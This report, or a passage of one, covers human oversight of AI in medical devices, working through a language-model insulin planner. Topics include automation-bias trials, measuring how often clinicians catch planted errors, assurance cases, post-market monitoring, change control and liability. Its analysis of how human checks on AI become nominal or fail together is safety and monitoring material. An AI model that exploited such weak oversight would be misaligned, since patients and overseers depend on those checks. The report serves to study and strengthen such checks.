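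Both experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, so their differences combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* separates the two by measuring people's accuracy before and after they saw the AI's feedback on X-ray images. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6 points.

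On these figures, an AI that was wrong in a fraction p of cases would change average accuracy by:

13.4 × (1 − p) − 4.8 × p

This stays positive until the AI is wrong 74% of the time, or 58% for students. The average benefit can therefore be large despite automation bias. But an average counts all errors equally, and approving a ratio of 6 g per unit is far more dangerous than failing to improve a ratio that is slightly too weak.

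*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the best result for oversight, from a randomised crossover trial in lung pathology. In the trial's first period, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with AI as without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 of these, or one in ten, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, although some pathologists in the other readings may have made the same mistake without AI.

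The results may vary so much partly because the AI's error rate differed between studies. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with 2.3% in the pathology trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of a method for making doctors more careful, included wrong advice in three of its six cases. People who see that many errors may become suspicious, while those who see one error in 50 may stop checking for them. A manufacturer should therefore be cautious about applying a result from one error rate to a device with another.

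AI advice can also help experienced people. When AI acted as a second reader of chest X-rays being checked for a collapsed lung, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*.

It is less clear that adding a person improves on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion. However, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the later trials. The trials used test cases in which the doctors and the AI had the same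 written information, whereas a doctor in a clinic can also question the patient.

### What insulin users do

Many adolescents skip or delay the meal doses that a hybrid closed loop depends on. In interviews by Lawton and colleagues, users and parents valued the closed loop partly because it made up for forgotten doses and miscounted carbohydrate. One adolescent expected everything to be fine after a missed dose because the system would correct for it. The system can only partly do so, because the controller responds late. The interviews can't show whether people forgot more doses once they had the closed loop.

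Trust took several weeks to develop. At first, some users overrode the system because it seemed too slow. One parent kept intervening when their child's glucose fell, and found that control improved once they stopped. Several people became more comfortable after learning that the algorithm adapts to the previous few days, which explained why it did badly on the first days of a holiday. A manufacturer could prevent some unnecessary overrides by explaining this adaptation during training.

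Later, most participants still intervened, but for better reasons. Some noticed glucose rising, remembered a biscuit they hadn't counted, and gave a correction based on information the controller lacked. Some also wanted a way to tell the system about a busy day or a harder workout than usual. The sample was small, and because participants came from a clinical trial, they were probably more motivated than most users.

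The study of CamAPS FX's Boost setting found almost no difference in time below 70 mg/dL between days with and without Boost. The 95% confidence interval allows for at most about one extra minute a day with Boost. This is encouraging evidence that users can safely ask for more insulin when the controller still sets the dose, especially because they used Boost on harder days, when they spent 2.4% of the time above 300 mg/dL, compared with 1.0% on other days.

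The study has two weaknesses that could hide harm. Ware and colleagues counted each day from midnight to midnight, so if someone used Boost at 11 p.m. and had a low at 2 a.m., the low counted towards the next day. They also included only people with at least ten Boost days, which would exclude anyone who stopped using the setting early because of a bad low.

Alerts can prompt useful action, as they did for some of the people Lawton and colleagues interviewed and for the six students who tried the GlucOS alerts. But too many false alarms can make a sensitive alarm less effective. Suppose a pump's tube fails once every 60 days. Alarm A detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm every week, so only about one alarm in ten is real. Alarm B detects 80% but gives only two false alarms in 60 days. If users respond properly to 60% of A's alarms and 90% of B's, then:

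- failures that users fix after alarm A: 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%
- failures that users fix after alarm B: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

These response rates are invented, and a real team would have to measure them in people's homes over months. A would do better in a test of the alarm alone, although B protects more people.

### Is the human check only nominal?

Critics argue that a person in the loop often does little more than sign off. If the planner is nearly always right, the reviewer gets little practice at finding errors and has little reason to expect one. The reviewer may also have too little time to check properly. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that designers must keep the person actively involved, and that hospitals must preserve the expertise that oversight depends on. A pathologist who no longer examines slides independently will eventually be unable to judge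 the AI's reading of them.

The reply is that these are faults in the task, which designers can fix. The experiments partly support this view, but they also show that several obvious remedies work less well than expected.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations of AI advice don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A planner should therefore make checking easy, for example by showing the doses that the old and new ratios give for a typical meal. A clinician can judge a change from 6 units to 10 for the same meal more quickly than a paragraph of reasoning.

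Changing the order of the task is more promising. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. A clinic could ask the clinician to look at the readings and enter a provisional ratio before seeing the planner's proposal. This takes longer, though. The 2026 trial, in which AI helped as either a first or a second opinion, also suggests that order may affect average performance less than it affects deference.

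Designers can also have the AI withhold uncertain advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but made clinicians miss more cases. One plausible reason is that people take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar error in other automated systems, where users overlook problems that the system fails to flag. If a planner can't assess a patient because half the readings are missing, the screen should show this.

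Giving people more time may help, but the evidence is weak. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, about 7% of cases showed automation bias, meaning an error that would have been unlikely without the AI's advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though the researchers caution that they had too few such cases to reliably detect an effect. It did seem to make the errors more severe.

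The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience complacency, missed warnings and automation faults in practice sessions. An anaesthetist who has once been misled by a simulated sensor fault will probably watch more carefully, but the effect may fade, so the training may need repeating.

Both sides are right about some devices. A quick approval button for a planner that is wrong once in 50 proposals is likely to be a check in name only, while a clinician who has to ask when the patient takes their doses may well catch a serious error. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people have the power to override the system, but that doesn't ensure they will catch its errors, so the manufacturer has to measure whether they do.

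### Measuring oversight

The acceptance rate is easy to measure but tells us very little. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and three clinicians each review all of them:

| Clinician | Wrong proposals rejected, out of 20 | Right proposals rejected, out of 980 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects some at random | About 1 | About 63 | 93.6% |
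| Checks each proposal | 15 | 49 | 93.6% |

The second and third clinicians have the same acceptance rate, but only the third protects patients. Their *detection rates*, the shares of wrong proposals they catch, are about 6% and 75%.

To measure how often clinicians catch wrong proposals, the team has to know which proposals are wrong. One method is to plant errors. *Trust or Verify?*, a trial registration, describes a plan to do this with ChatGPT-4o's advice to doctors. In a working clinic, the software would have to stop a planted error from reaching a pump if a clinician approved it. The errors also need to be rare enough to keep conditions realistic, so measurement is slow. At one error in 50, a team needs 1,000 reviews to observe 20 errors, and if clinicians catch 15 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

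Response time matters only in comparison with the time available. Suppose a sleeping user's glucose is 80 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, and the aim is to keep it above 54. That leaves 26 minutes. If the alarm comes five minutes late because of sensor delay, and sugar takes 15 minutes to work, then:

26 − 5 − 15 = 6 minutes

Manufacturers should report how many people respond in time, counting those who never respond as failures, because an average response time can look safe even when some users respond too late. For example, if nine users in ten take three minutes to start eating and the tenth takes 20, the average is 4.7 minutes, but the tenth user is still too late.

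The third measure is the rate of *wrong overrides*, in which a person blocks or changes a correct action. In the table, the careful clinician wrongly rejects 5% of the good proposals. For an insulin user, a wrong override might be an extra correction dose when the controller has already given enough. The device's log can show that the user intervened, but the team may need a simulation to estimate what would have happened without the extra dose, and an interview to learn whether the user had eaten something that justified it.

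These measures should be considered together, because a clinician who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. The careful clinician stops 15 wrong proposals but also rejects 49 good ones. That is worthwhile if the wrong proposals could cause severe lows and the good ones would only have reduced mild highs two weeks sooner, but not if the planner's errors were harmless and the delays left patients with dangerously high glucose.

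## Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a device is safe enough for a stated use. It explains how the results of different tests fit together. For example, the maker of an insulin planner may finish testing with a simulation report, a clinical trial and a study in which clinicians caught 15 of 20 planted errors. Each report covers a different question, so without that explanation an assessor could read all three and still not know whether the product is safe. When an assurance case concerns only safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

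### From test results to an argument

The FDA's public summary for Tandem's Mobi insulin pump includes a test of how long the pump takes to raise an alarm when its tube is blocked. After a dose of 2.5 units or more, the alarm came within three minutes. With background insulin at 2 units an hour it took up to two hours, and at the lowest rate, 0.1 units an hour, up to 36 hours.

A reader can't tell from these figures whether the pump is safe. Thirty-six hours without insulin could be very dangerous, but perhaps it would never come to that. An assurance case has to settle the matter, and it does so with five elements:

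- The *claim* is a statement that is either true or false: a blocked tube will not leave an adult without insulin long enough to cause serious harm.
- The *evidence* is the set of alarm times.
- The *argument* links the two: even if background insulin is very low, the adult takes a meal dose several times a day, and a dose of 2.5 units or more sets off the alarm within three minutes.
- The *context* states where the claim applies, here to adults who take meal doses of at least that size.
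- An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proving it, here that the adult keeps announcing meals.

The argument fails for a small child whose meal doses are all below 2.5 units, and the assumption fails for a pump that needs no meal announcements. Neither problem appears in the test report. In a technical specification on assurance cases for health software, ISO (2025) describes an argument without evidence as unfounded and evidence without an argument as unexplained.

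Large cases have many layers of claims, so engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain the claims (called "goals"), parallelograms contain the strategies for splitting claims into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom contain the evidence. The ISO specification recommends working downwards by stating the goal and its context, choosing and justifying a strategy, then repeating until each remaining goal is small enough for evidence to support directly.

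### Where regulators ask for one

The clearest request for a safety assurance case is in the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which recommends including one in 510(k) submissions for infusion pumps. The agency had studied injury reports and recalls from many manufacturers and concluded that better design checks could have prevented many of the injuries. It published a draft of the document in April 2010. That August, Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that the first attempts were inadequate. According to the FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the agency then piloted the use of assurance cases in device review with infusion pumps.

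The guidance is still current. It doesn't prescribe a format, and manufacturers can reuse their ISO 14971 files. But the FDA wants them to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control and to justify each pass mark. It also recommends a "confidence case", a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. FDA reviewers compare the arguments with reports from devices already in use, and the agency suggests that manufacturers do the same.

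The guidance covers Class II pumps regulated under 21 CFR 880.5725, including ordinary insulin pumps. Pumps that accept commands from an external controller, such as the Mobi, fall under a different regulation. The FDA summary for the Mobi doesn't mention an assurance case, but it describes much of the same content: a hazard analysis traced to design controls, human factors tests, bench tests and data logging. It doesn't explain why a 36-hour wait for an alarm is acceptable. The full submission may explain this, but readers of the public summary have to work out the reason themselves.

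In England, the standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software to give a clinical safety case report to the organisation that will use their product, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, that organisation then assesses the risks in its own setting. This division makes sense for a planner, since the manufacturer can't know how much time a particular clinic gives its staff to review proposals. The 2018 versions of both standards cover medical devices, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Health bodies must "have regard to" them, and recent changes in the law would allow stricter duties in future versions.

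Many organisations don't follow the standards. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a survey that found 14,848 digital technologies in use in NHS organisations. Of these, 70% had no documented safety assurance and 17% had full assurance. The survey covered all kinds of digital health products, so the rate for closed-loop devices could be quite different.

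### The 2022 template

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents an assurance case template for devices whose controllers include machine learning and applies it to an artificial pancreas. In this example, a neural network predicts glucose and a separate algorithm uses the predictions to choose the insulin dose.

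The template splits the top claim, that the whole controller is safe and effective, into two. One claim is that the dosing algorithm is safe *if* the predictions are accurate, and the other is that the prediction component is good enough. A team can then examine each claim separately, but both must use the same definition of "accurate", because a network with a small average error could still occasionally make an error too large for the dosing algorithm to tolerate.

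The template also marks each place where the content depends on whether the device is for one patient or a population, because safe thresholds differ between people.

To support the prediction claim, the researchers then simulated 30 patients for 40 days and discarded ten whose data included impossible negative glucose values. The network predicted glucose up to 30 minutes ahead with a typical error of 3.03 mg/dL, well below their limit of 12.

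They also used formal verification to check whether the network had learned basic physiology, such as the fact that a large meal raises glucose. At first, the network violated every property they checked. After they narrowed the conditions and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error, some properties held. But some that held for one network failed for a larger one, and vice versa.

Such a small error can be misleading partly because only 0.11% of the readings were low, or about 250 out of 230,000. If the network had been wrong by 40 mg/dL on every low reading and perfect on the rest, its typical error (the root mean square) would still have been only 1.3 mg/dL.

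One entry in the list of requirements is also a problem, because it has the controller give additional insulin while glucose is below a target, which would make low glucose worse. Presumably a "not" is missing. Bagheri and colleagues assume that experts have already checked the controller's requirements, but this entry is a good reason to make that check part of the assurance case.

They left one large branch undeveloped: whether the network works safely once it is part of the complete system. They also listed several open problems:

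- tracing a violated property back to the training data or the network's structure
- making a network respect physiology while it learns
- verifying recurrent networks, a common type for data that unfold over time
- keeping a case valid when the model continues to learn in use
- measuring how much confidence the combined evidence justifies
- building software that helps people write and review cases

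Later work has made some progress on the last three. The ISO specification includes a pattern for AI assurance cases and a procedure for updating a case when the product changes. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores whether language models can review cases written in GSN. Such models could help reviewers find missing links, but a model that reads only the case can't discover that a trial was badly run. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) point out that for systems that keep changing, existing methods update the case only after events that someone specified in advance, which probably wouldn't include a patient taking up running.

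### A fragment for the insulin planner

Suppose the planner in the insulin example reviews the carbohydrate ratio every two weeks. A checker rejects any proposed ratio outside 9 to 11 g per unit, and the rest need a clinician's approval. The assurance case must support the claim that the planner's changes to settings do not cause severe low glucose.

Nobody could prove that this will never happen, so the claim needs a number. Here it is fewer than one severe low per 1,000 patient-years. Testing that directly would take 3,000 patient-years without a single case, far more than a manufacturer can collect before release. The case therefore has to build the top claim from smaller ones:

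- *Top claim:* The planner's changes cause fewer than one severe low per 1,000 patient-years.
- *Context:* Adults with type 1 diabetes whose correct ratio is 10 g per unit, using named versions of the planner, checker and controller.
- *Assumption:* Patients keep their low-glucose alarms switched on.
- *Argument:* A wrong proposal causes a severe low only if it passes the checker, the clinician approves it, the controller can't make up for the surplus insulin, and the patient doesn't eat sugar in time.

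| Who or what | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | At most 2% of its proposals are wrong | Test cases with known answers, including late dosing; a silent trial in a clinic |
| Checker | No ratio outside 9 to 11 reaches the pump, however many changes the planner makes | A proof or exhaustive test of the rule; tests with repeated and lost commands |
| Clinician | Rejects at least 75% of wrong proposals | A study with planted errors, larger than the one with 20 |
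| Controller | With a ratio wrong by up to 1 g, prevents a dangerous low after 95% of meals | Simulations with varied meals, exercise and insulin sensitivity; a home trial |
| Patient | Eats sugar in time after 95% of alarms | Alarms on unannounced nights, with at least 59 participants and no failures |

The percentages are invented. Multiplying the failure rates gives the chance that one proposal leads to a severe low, if every dangerous low that the patient doesn't treat becomes severe:

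0.02 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 80,000

With 26 proposals a year, that gives one severe low in about 3,000 patient-years, well within the limit, but the calculation wrongly counts only one meal for each bad ratio. A bad ratio stays in the pump for two weeks, or about 42 meals, and the controller and patient can fail at any of them. The true figure could be up to 42 times as high, or about 14 severe lows per 1,000 patient-years. The top claim can be false even if all five studies are sound, so an assessor has to check the argument as well as the reports.

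### Attacking the fragment

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt an assurance case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters (reasons to think a claim is false) from undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt the support for it). A severe low caused by a planner's change would help rebut the top claim. Finding out that the alarm study used only people who were awake would undercut the study's support for that claim.

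**Shared causes of failure.** The multiplication above also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. To see how much this matters, take two safeguards that each miss 10% of wrong proposals, perhaps an automatic data check and a very careful clinician. The chance that both miss is:

chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has missed

- if they are independent: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
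- if they always fail together: 0.1 × 1 = 10%

In the second case, which can easily happen, the second safeguard adds nothing. Suppose that 10 of every 100 wrong proposals are for patients who dose 20 minutes late, and the records don't show the delay. The data check and the clinician each catch the other 90 but miss these 10, because they rely on the same records. Separate studies would correctly find that each misses 10%, and a team that multiplied the two rates would expect one error in 100 to get through, when ten would.

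Giving both safeguards the same errors and counting how many get past both would show whether they fail independently. A better design would also give them different information, for example by having the clinician ask the patient about timing. Adding sensors or checks doesn't guarantee independence. In a drone example, Gohar and colleagues describe a safety argument that relied on combining several sensors to make detection more reliable. When the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors.

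The fragment relies on an untested assumption that patients keep their alarms on. Suppose that staff set up the phones in the alarm study and turned up the volume for every participant. The study would then show that people wake when the alarm sounds, but not that it will sound in an ordinary bedroom. This worry is realistic because the FDA's infusion pump guidance lists users muffling the speaker as one cause of missed warnings.

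*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2025) phrases such doubts as statements that begin with "unless", which is a useful way to look for them. For example, the patient will respond in time unless the phone is on silent, its battery is flat or the patient has been drinking. The team can then study how often these things happen, change the design so that the alarm overrides silent mode, or lower the 95% in the claim.

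**Evidence from a different software version.** Suppose the home trial used a controller that assumes insulin wears off evenly over six hours, and the release version assumes five. Three hours after a 6-unit dose, the old version counts 3 units on board and the new one counts 2.4. If glucose is high enough to need a correction, the new version may give 0.6 units more. The trial doesn't show whether this extra insulin, which is enough to lower glucose by another 30 mg/dL, is safe.

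Reusing evidence can be reasonable. According to Innolitics' *SmartGuard technology; Predictive Low Glucose technology*, the FDA cleared Medtronic's SmartGuard insulin controller in January 2026 without new clinical studies because the company relied on evidence from its earlier approved submissions. But the manufacturer has to argue that any differences from the tested version don't matter. The infusion pump guidance calls for manufacturers to describe how each tested unit relates to the finished device. Machine learning makes the argument harder because properties of one network may not carry over to another, as Bagheri and colleagues found. Evidence about how people use a device can also go out of date, because clinicians may check a more accurate planner less carefully.

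### The problem of confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want to sell the device, and their task is to show that it is safe. Critics argue that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to explain away evidence against it.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British Nimrod, a military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has made similar criticisms of safety cases in general. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

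A critic in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread about an article in that newspaper, argues that independent reviewers have the same bias as the case's authors, and would rather have regulators set specific rules based on past experience. Such rules work fairly well for insulin controllers, which the FDA knows well enough to regulate through special controls. They are much less helpful for an AI planner because there is hardly any past experience to base them on.

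Supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They also say it is largely an open question whether safety cases are effective enough to justify their cost.

The main proposed remedy is to make looking for faults a regular part of building the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for defeaters throughout development and documenting each one and the response to it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds the rule that a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt.

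*Assurance 2.0* also suggests writing a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false. For the planner, it might run as follows. A patient usually doses late, so glucose runs high after meals. The planner proposes 9 g per unit, the checker passes it, and the clinician approves it. One evening the patient doses on time for a 60 g meal and then goes for a hard bike ride, which makes each unit of insulin lower glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 50:

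- with the old ratio: 110 + 300 − 6 × 60 = 50 mg/dL
- with the new ratio: 110 + 300 − 6.67 × 60 = 10 mg/dL

To keep glucose at 70, the controller would have to withhold background insulin for 20 minutes with the old ratio and an hour with the new one. The team now has a specific scenario to simulate, one it might never have thought of while trying to prove the device safe.

Recording defeaters can also become a paperwork exercise. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, recording who found it, what it assumes, which version it affects and what risk remains. But they warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its records with trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones. *Assurance 2.0* describes outside reviewers as a good defence against bias, but notes that they usually arrive late. A manufacturer could bring them in while the design is still easy to change,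 and ask them to write the countercase.

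## Monitoring, updates and liability after release

The countercase for the insulin planner ends with a patient whose glucose is very low after a bike ride. If that happens to a real user, the manufacturer has to find out whether the planner's ratio caused it and whether other users are at risk. The patient may want to know who should pay. The answers depend heavily on what the device recorded.

### What to log

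The FDA suggests that a closed-loop device log its variables and settings, every change of mode (including fallback), the number of clinician interventions, all user input, and anything else an investigator would need to find the root cause of an injury. The number of interventions is of little use by itself. An investigator needs to know, for example, that the user gave 2 extra units of insulin at 21:05 with glucose at 190 mg/dL, and a daily total of three interventions doesn't include those details.

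The log also has to distinguish events that look alike. Suppose the only record is that the pump gave 12 units for a 60 g meal. The user may have entered the meal twice, which calls for a better screen, or the controller may have repeated a command after losing the connection, which calls for a software fix. To tell these apart, the device has to record the user's entry, the controller's command and the pump's confirmation separately, using synchronized clocks. If the pump's clock runs two minutes behind the phone's, a dose can appear to precede the entry that caused it.

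A planner adds more to record:

- the readings and other data it used
- its full output, including the proposed ratio
- the exact versions of the language model, its instructions and the checker
- the checker's result and the limits it applied
- what the clinician's screen displayed, how long it was open and what the clinician decided
- when the new setting took effect on the pump

The manufacturer should save the language model's actual inputs and outputs, because the model can answer the same question differently when run again, and its supplier may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone investigates.

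The log is easy to store, since a reading every five minutes makes only about 105,000 a year. Protecting privacy is harder, because anyone who reads the log can tell when a person eats, sleeps and exercises. The manufacturer therefore has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

### Reporting harm

Under US regulations (21 CFR part 803), a manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices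 are exempt, and patients can report voluntarily.

User error counts as a contribution, so a manufacturer can't ignore a case of severe hypoglycemia just because the user caused it by entering a meal twice.

In the EU, the MDR requires manufacturers to report most serious incidents within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in health within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within two days.

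All of these systems depend on someone suspecting that the device is at fault. A patient who has a severe blood sugar low after cycling may blame the ride and never mention it. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that more than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation, but regulators have no central way to track how they perform after release. The FDA has awarded a contract to start filling this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has also ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers for such monitoring.

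### Signals that come before injuries

Severe injuries are rare, so a manufacturer also needs measures that change sooner.

After release, the manufacturer should monitor how much time devices spend in fallback, broken down by phone, sensor and software version. Suppose 90,000 users spend 2% of the time in fallback, while 10,000 users with a new phone spend 12%. The overall figure is 3%, which looks like a small problem even though one user in ten loses automatic control for almost three hours a day.

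Override rates are harder to interpret. If clinicians used to reject 6% of the planner's proposals and now reject 1%, the proposals may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking. If their median review time has also dropped from 90 seconds to 8, the second explanation is more likely. The direction of the proposals is also worth monitoring, because a planner that strengthens the ratio in nine proposals out of ten may be misclassifying late doses as weak ratios.

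The patients can also change while the software stays the same. An insulin controller that did well in trials with adults of about 40 may later have many users over 70. These users are more likely to have kidney disease, which makes insulin last longer. The manufacturer should compare its current users with the people in its trials and check the results for each group.

### What a change control plan contains

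Suppose monitoring uncovers a problem that retraining could fix. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission before release. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like the one the FDA cleared for UpDoc, removes this step for the changes it covers. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

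- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether every device will get the same one.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release it.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

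In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that manufacturers limit the number of planned changes and make each one specific enough to test. The changes may improve performance, add compatible inputs or tailor the device to a subgroup of its authorised patients, but they must stay within its intended use. If a new version fails its tests because of the change, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell.

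RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Dabek and colleagues on devices from 2023 to 2025. They found that most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which they call a "missed opportunity". One possible reason for the low use is that a company must commit to tests and pass marks before it knows what it will want to change.

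### Retraining the controller

Suppose the controller in the insulin example uses a neural network to forecast glucose, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it every year on new records. The plan would keep the inputs, dose limits and adult patient population unchanged. The test data would have to come from people whose records were not used for training, and include plenty of low glucose readings, because a network with a small average error can still make large errors when forecasting lows.

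The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version just before it. If each version were compared only with the previous one, small losses could add up, as with the planner's 10% changes. For example, if the test allowed a loss of 1 percentage point of time in range per update, five updates could all pass and together lose 5 points.

The route for other changes would probably be as follows, assuming the plan describes the first three:

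| Change | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more adults, with the same inputs | Plan | Better performance for the same patients |
| Accept a new glucose sensor that meets the plan's accuracy limits | Plan | A new source of the same input |
| Retrain for adults over 65 | Plan | A subgroup of the authorised patients |
| Extend use from adults to children | New submission | New patients |
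| Stop requiring meal announcements | New submission | A new claim about what the device can do |
| Retrain as planned, but judge the forecasts against a different blood test | New submission | A departure from the protocol |

The last row follows an FDA example about software that recommends ventilator settings. The company retrains the software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the company needs a new submission. In another example, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions needs a new submission before it can advise patients directly. A planner that began sending its proposed ratios to patients instead of clinicians would also need a new submission.

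The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and it suggests setting boundaries on how far such updates can go.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier's update to its language model can change more than the planner's judgement. Hall Render notes that the underlying model may affect when a product refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running. A formatting change might be harmless if the checker catches the resulting error. For example, if a new version wrote "1:9" instead of "9", the software might read the ratio as 1, which the checker would reject as outside the limits of 9 to 11. A change in judgement is more dangerous, because the checker would accept a proposal of 9 g per unit for someone who should stay at 10.

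It is hard to write a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for replacing a supplier's model with a new version. The plan should describe how the new version was trained, which the supplier may keep secret. It should also describe the change specifically, but the device company can't know what the next version will be like. The company could propose tests that any new version must pass, but it is unclear whether the FDA would find this specific enough. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, UpDoc's plan doesn't list replacing the model, even though the company describes its product as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models.

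Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering options for handling changes after release, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before each change. The agency has also asked how companies should detect changes that a supplier makes.

The obvious way to check an update is to rerun a fixed set of cases, but the set has to be large enough to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose a new version doubles the planner's rate of wrong proposals from 2% to 4%. In 100 cases, the company would expect four errors instead of two, but an unchanged planner would make four or more about one time in seven. In 1,000 cases, the company would expect 40 errors instead of 20, and an unchanged planner would almost never make that many.

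If the supplier withdraws the old version before the tests are finished, the device company should turn the planner off. The pump would keep the ratio of 10 g per unit that the clinician last approved, and the patient would lose only future adjustments. This is an advantage of keeping the language model out of the fast loop. If the model were the controller, every user would have to go into fallback mode at once.

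### Who may be liable

The two most important kinds of claim are *product liability*, for harm caused by a defective product, and *negligence*, for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, the injured person often doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The manufacturer can face both kinds of claim over the design, testing, warnings or a slow response to a known fault. A hospital may be negligent if it gives staff too little training or time, and it is usually also liable for its employees' mistakes. A clinician has to provide the care that a competent colleague would. A court may reduce a patient's compensation if the patient was careless.

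A model supplier's liability is less certain. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and a company that makes a sound component is generally not liable for the finished product unless it took a substantial part in designing it. A device company should therefore settle in its contract with the supplier who pays if an unannounced change to the model hurts someone. McGuireWoods similarly advises healthcare providers to define when a doctor must intervene, document how oversight works, and review their vendor contracts and malpractice insurance.

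In most US states, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn about a prescription device by warning the clinician, who then has the added responsibility of informing the patient.

### How the FDA route affects lawsuits

Federal law prevents US states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. This restriction, called *pre-emption*, affects lawsuits because a verdict that a design was unsafe amounts to a state requirement for a different design.

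Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed a defective wire. The Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed, largely because the 510(k) review that brought the device to market had established only that it was equivalent to an older one. The FDA had not required any particular design.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The catheter had premarket approval (PMA), and manufacturers need the FDA's permission to change an approved design in ways that affect safety. The Court therefore ruled 8 to 1 that the approval imposed specific requirements, and it barred claims that the design or label should have been different. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims that the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

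The majority argued that a jury sees the patient a device has hurt but not those it has helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. This argument is reasonable for risks the agency knew about, but much weaker for a fault that appeared only after approval, since the FDA never had a chance to weigh it.

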